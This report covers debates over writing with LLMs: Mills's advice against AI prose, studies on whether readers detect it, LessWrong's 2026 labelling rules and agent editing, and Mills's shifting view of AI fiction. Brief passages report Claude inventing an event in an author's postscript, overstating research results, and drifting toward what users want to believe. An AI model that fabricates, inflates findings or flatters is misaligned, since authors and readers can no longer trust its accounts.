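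Mills gives an example from his own work, when he was revising the abstract of an academic paper to satisfy its reviewers. The person running the project had encouraged him to use AI to meet the deadlines. He gave Claude the paper and the reviewers' comments, and the abstract it wrote looked good when he skimmed it. He rewrote it from scratch anyway, and only then noticed that Claude had included things the abstract didn't need and emphasised things that weren't very important. When he showed Claude his version, it raised two small points. He agreed with one and fixed it in his own words.

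Mills is happy for authors to use LLMs to find sources, if they check them as they would check an eager intern's first-day work and expect to discard most of them. He also lets authors ask for a fact-check, if they expect it to miss some errors and include some quibbles. They can use LLMs to help clarify their thoughts, but he thinks they should then write the text themselves. He makes no edits with LLMs for the feedback service.

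### Whether readers really notice

One commenter argued that Mills couldn't know how often readers notice LLM text. Readers remember the LLM text they spot, but nobody tells them about the text that fooled them. The commenter compared them to people who were sure they could hear the difference between MP3s and uncompressed music. These listeners could recognize badly made MP3s, but when an MP3 sounded fine, they assumed it was uncompressed and never found out they were wrong.

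Mills didn't really dispute this. "If you can fool me, we both win," he wrote. He defended the advice on the grounds that he saw a great deal of bad LLM writing from people who didn't think there was a problem. Making an exception for people who were good at it wouldn't stop them, he argued, because they believe they are good at it. He compared his advice to telling the public not to go cave diving and letting the few experts ignore him. He also conceded that skilled users might far outnumber the clumsy ones, and that his doubt about this might be a prejudice he couldn't shake.

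The commenter then asked Claude Opus 4.6 and ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking to review studies from 2025 and 2026 in which readers judged texts without knowing who or what had written them. According to the commenter's summary, most readers did no better than chance at identifying AI text. Expert LLM users and people trained in detection did better, though the evidence was somewhat mixed. This was largely because they had learned particular signs, not because they thought the writing was worse. Simple measures, such as giving the model a persona, made the text much harder to identify. Most of the data came from models of 2023 and 2024, such as ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 2. The commenter expected people to do worse against current models, but Mills guessed that attentive readers were improving faster than the models were losing their distinctive style.

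A short summary of a review by two LLMs is weak evidence against Mills's broader claim that AI prose seems suspicious to "most human beings". It is compatible with his narrower claim that attentive people who aren't newcomers will know when prose is AI-written. Many LessWrong readers use LLMs heavily, so they probably resemble the experts in those studies more than they resemble the average participant.

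LessWrong provides at least one case of the kind the commenter had in mind. After the 2026 policy came out, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda said LLMs had helped him substantially with four popular posts. He usually dictates a full rough draft, gives the recording to Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. Moderators went back to the four posts and found nothing wrong, and the site's detector scored all four at 0.0. The posts were popular, so readers evidently hadn't left. But because Nanda starts with a complete draft in his own words, his posts are much stronger evidence against Mills's claim about noticing than against his claim about thinking.

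Two other users found that they had overrated their LLM text, as Mills would have predicted. One was two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts that they had dictated and Claude had cleaned up, and had seen no loss of quality. On rereading the transcripts, this user found them "basically useless" and began rewriting them by hand, though they mostly blamed their own dictation for lacking detail. The other posted a comment along with a shorter version by Claude Opus 4.6 that they considered better. Raemon replied that the AI version seemed to contain much less. The user reread it, agreed, and said that when text looks good at first glance, it is easy to let it through without the usual self-criticism.

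### Other objections

One commenter called LLMs a staggering improvement in the lives of the many people who write in English as a second language. Journals reject broken English, and not every researcher can afford an editor or has a colleague willing to correct papers for free. Mills had discussed these writers sympathetically in *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT*, but warned that a model will translate or edit into its own style, and that readers will then assume a chatbot's flattery has carried the author away. He thought broken English put people off less than LLM prose did. He considered it almost certainly fine to ask a model to correct only completely objective typos, but thought LLM translation was probably a bad idea on a forum like LessWrong.

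This advice is for one audience, and the commenter was mainly describing another. Writers have little choice when a journal rejects broken English. Even so, the commenter reported that nearly all PhD applications from non-native speakers now share the same LLM style, so readers learn nothing from it, and that a letter in a good human style stands out. Free human editing is unusually valuable to non-native speakers, at least for posts that qualify for LessWrong's service.

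Another commenter thought the objection to LLM prose depended on the type of document. They let Claude write technical specifications and research papers, where readers only want the decisions or results, but they didn't let it write blog essays or book chapters. Someone replied that this might work for a paper that reports a single experiment, but that Claude overstated results so often that writing the paper by hand sometimes seemed easier. Mills's abstract is a similar case, because Claude's version had the wrong emphasis even though nobody reads an abstract for its author's personality.

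The longest reply was Stafiniak's *In Defense of Writing With an LLM* (2026), which he wrote with Claude for a philosophy blog they produce together. Stafiniak thinks Mills is worried about an outdated problem. He argues that a recent model can do more than polish a vague idea. It builds a coherent picture, with arguments and citations, that drifts toward whatever the user would like to be true, and this can mislead even an author who thought carefully before starting.

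Stafiniak defends the practice mainly because it saves time. He has a full-time job, and without Claude his ideas would have stayed in notebooks and chat logs. He says that for many people the alternative to an AI-written text is no text, and that insisting on human prose is easier for someone like Mills, who works with prose for a living. He also thinks good writing was always a poor guide to good thinking, particularly in philosophy, and that readers should judge the ideas on their merits. But readers use shortcuts because judging every text on its merits takes too long. Stafiniak was publishing about one article a day, so his readers could end up spending much of the time he saved on evaluating his articles.

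Stafiniak's essay defends this way of writing, but he is frank about its drawbacks. Some of the arguments and examples are Claude's, and he keeps them because they are interesting rather than because they are exactly what he would have written. His postscript begins by saying that a friend challenged the authors after reading a draft. Stafiniak then explains in brackets that the friend hadn't seen the article and that Claude had jumped to conclusions. To his credit, he left the error visible, but Claude had still made up an event in his life.

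### A change of mind about fiction

Mills has changed his view of AI prose at least once. In *AI Can't Write Good Fiction* (early 2025), he reviewed stories by DeepSeek, a Chinese model with a reputation for creative writing, and one by an unreleased OpenAI model. He had asked DeepSeek for a story that might get into *SmokeLong*, a leading magazine for very short fiction, and it wrote about a grieving woman whose shadow comes loose. He wrote that grief is the most basic theme in the genre and a shadow is the most basic metaphor for it. He thought the models made the most obvious choice at every level, from plot to individual words.

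Three months later he published *ok ai can write pretty good fiction now*. The writer Kaj Sotala had shown him some better examples of AI fiction, so he tried Claude 4 Opus. He asked for a subtle story about a modern relationship, then for a sparer, happier one. The model wrote about a woman who oversleeps, calls in sick and spends the morning at a farmers' market with her partner. Mills thought a decent literary review, though not one of the very best, could plausibly accept work of this quality. He cautioned that the story was extremely short, that he had experimented for only about an hour, and that the models kept reusing details such as a minor character singing in a courtyard.

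Mills's edits to the story met some resistance. He objected to the phrase "buying vegetables they didn't need" because he thought either everyone needs vegetables or nobody does. One reader had found that line touching because it showed a couple who were at the market to enjoy themselves, not to shop. Another reader dismissed the story as slop. Mills had told an interviewer in 2012 that a human editor is one reader with his own taste.

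The Thing of Things blog post *AIs can beat human fiction writers because humans are bad at writing* discusses a test of AI against professional authors at very short fiction. It concludes that AI can apparently beat the professionals, at least with undiscerning readers, but mostly because the professionals' stories were so bad. Many of these professionals may have been novelists with little practice at the form.

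Mills could keep his later advice about essays despite all of this. Better prose weakens his complaint that LLM writing is a slog, but it strengthens his main worry, because readers find it even harder to tell good ideas from bad ones by how they are written.

### LessWrong's rules and its AI commenters

LessWrong's early 2025 policy barred first-time writers from using any AI text. Established users could use AI assistance if they vouched for everything, avoided typical AI-assistant style and spent at least a minute on every 50 words, or about 34 minutes on a post of average length. In practice the style rule amounted to a ban, which moderators applied fairly consistently to new users and very inconsistently to everyone else.

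The team replaced most of this policy in March 2026, when it launched the new post editor. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* justifies the new rules by treating a post as a kind of testimony. Readers take each sentence as something the author believes, and asking an author to defend a claim is pointless if they neither wrote it nor agree with it.

Authors must now put "LLM output" in a special block that names the model. The term covers text that an LLM wrote, even if a person then revised it, and text that a person wrote and an LLM substantially revised. Authors don't have to mark text that an LLM only lightly edited, or text they wrote in their own words after using an LLM for research. Habryka drew the line for substantial revision somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs. He didn't object to authors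 using a model to transcribe dictation or suggest moving a section. Software rejects posts if the text outside the blocks scores too high for LLM content. The team extended that check to established users and said it would lower the threshold.

The rules don't restrict human editors, so an author can accept a whole rewritten paragraph from Mills without labelling it. The reasoning about testimony seems to apply to him too, since the team says it is enough that someone else produced the text. The risk is smaller with Mills because he offers suggestions one at a time and the author can ask him what he meant.

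Some users thought the policy treated very different kinds of assistance as the same. Others couldn't tell where the blocks ended, because little besides the font distinguished them from ordinary text. Raemon wanted to discourage LLM text more strongly than the policy did, and cited Mills's March essay in support.

LessWrong does not appear to have replaced these rules. The EA Forum (2026) changed its own rules in July, after finding that some authors disclosed AI use unnecessarily while others passed off low-effort generated posts as heavily edited. It began labelling posts automatically according to their score on Pangram, an AI-text detector that its moderators had found remarkably accurate.

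LessWrong's new editor also lets AI agents work on a draft directly. The author changes the sharing settings and gives the agent a link. An agent with permission to edit can insert and rewrite text, while one with permission only to comment can leave remarks in the margin and suggest changes. The author accepts or rejects each suggestion, much as they would one from Mills. At launch this worked with coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and with Claude's website after a change of settings, but not with ChatGPT's website.

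One user said they would never publish text that an LLM had edited, but they constantly asked LLMs for suggestions and made the changes by hand. A member of the team replied that this avoided the main problem with LLM editing, and that not doing it for serious writing was arguably a mistake. The team had built the commenting feature for that purpose.
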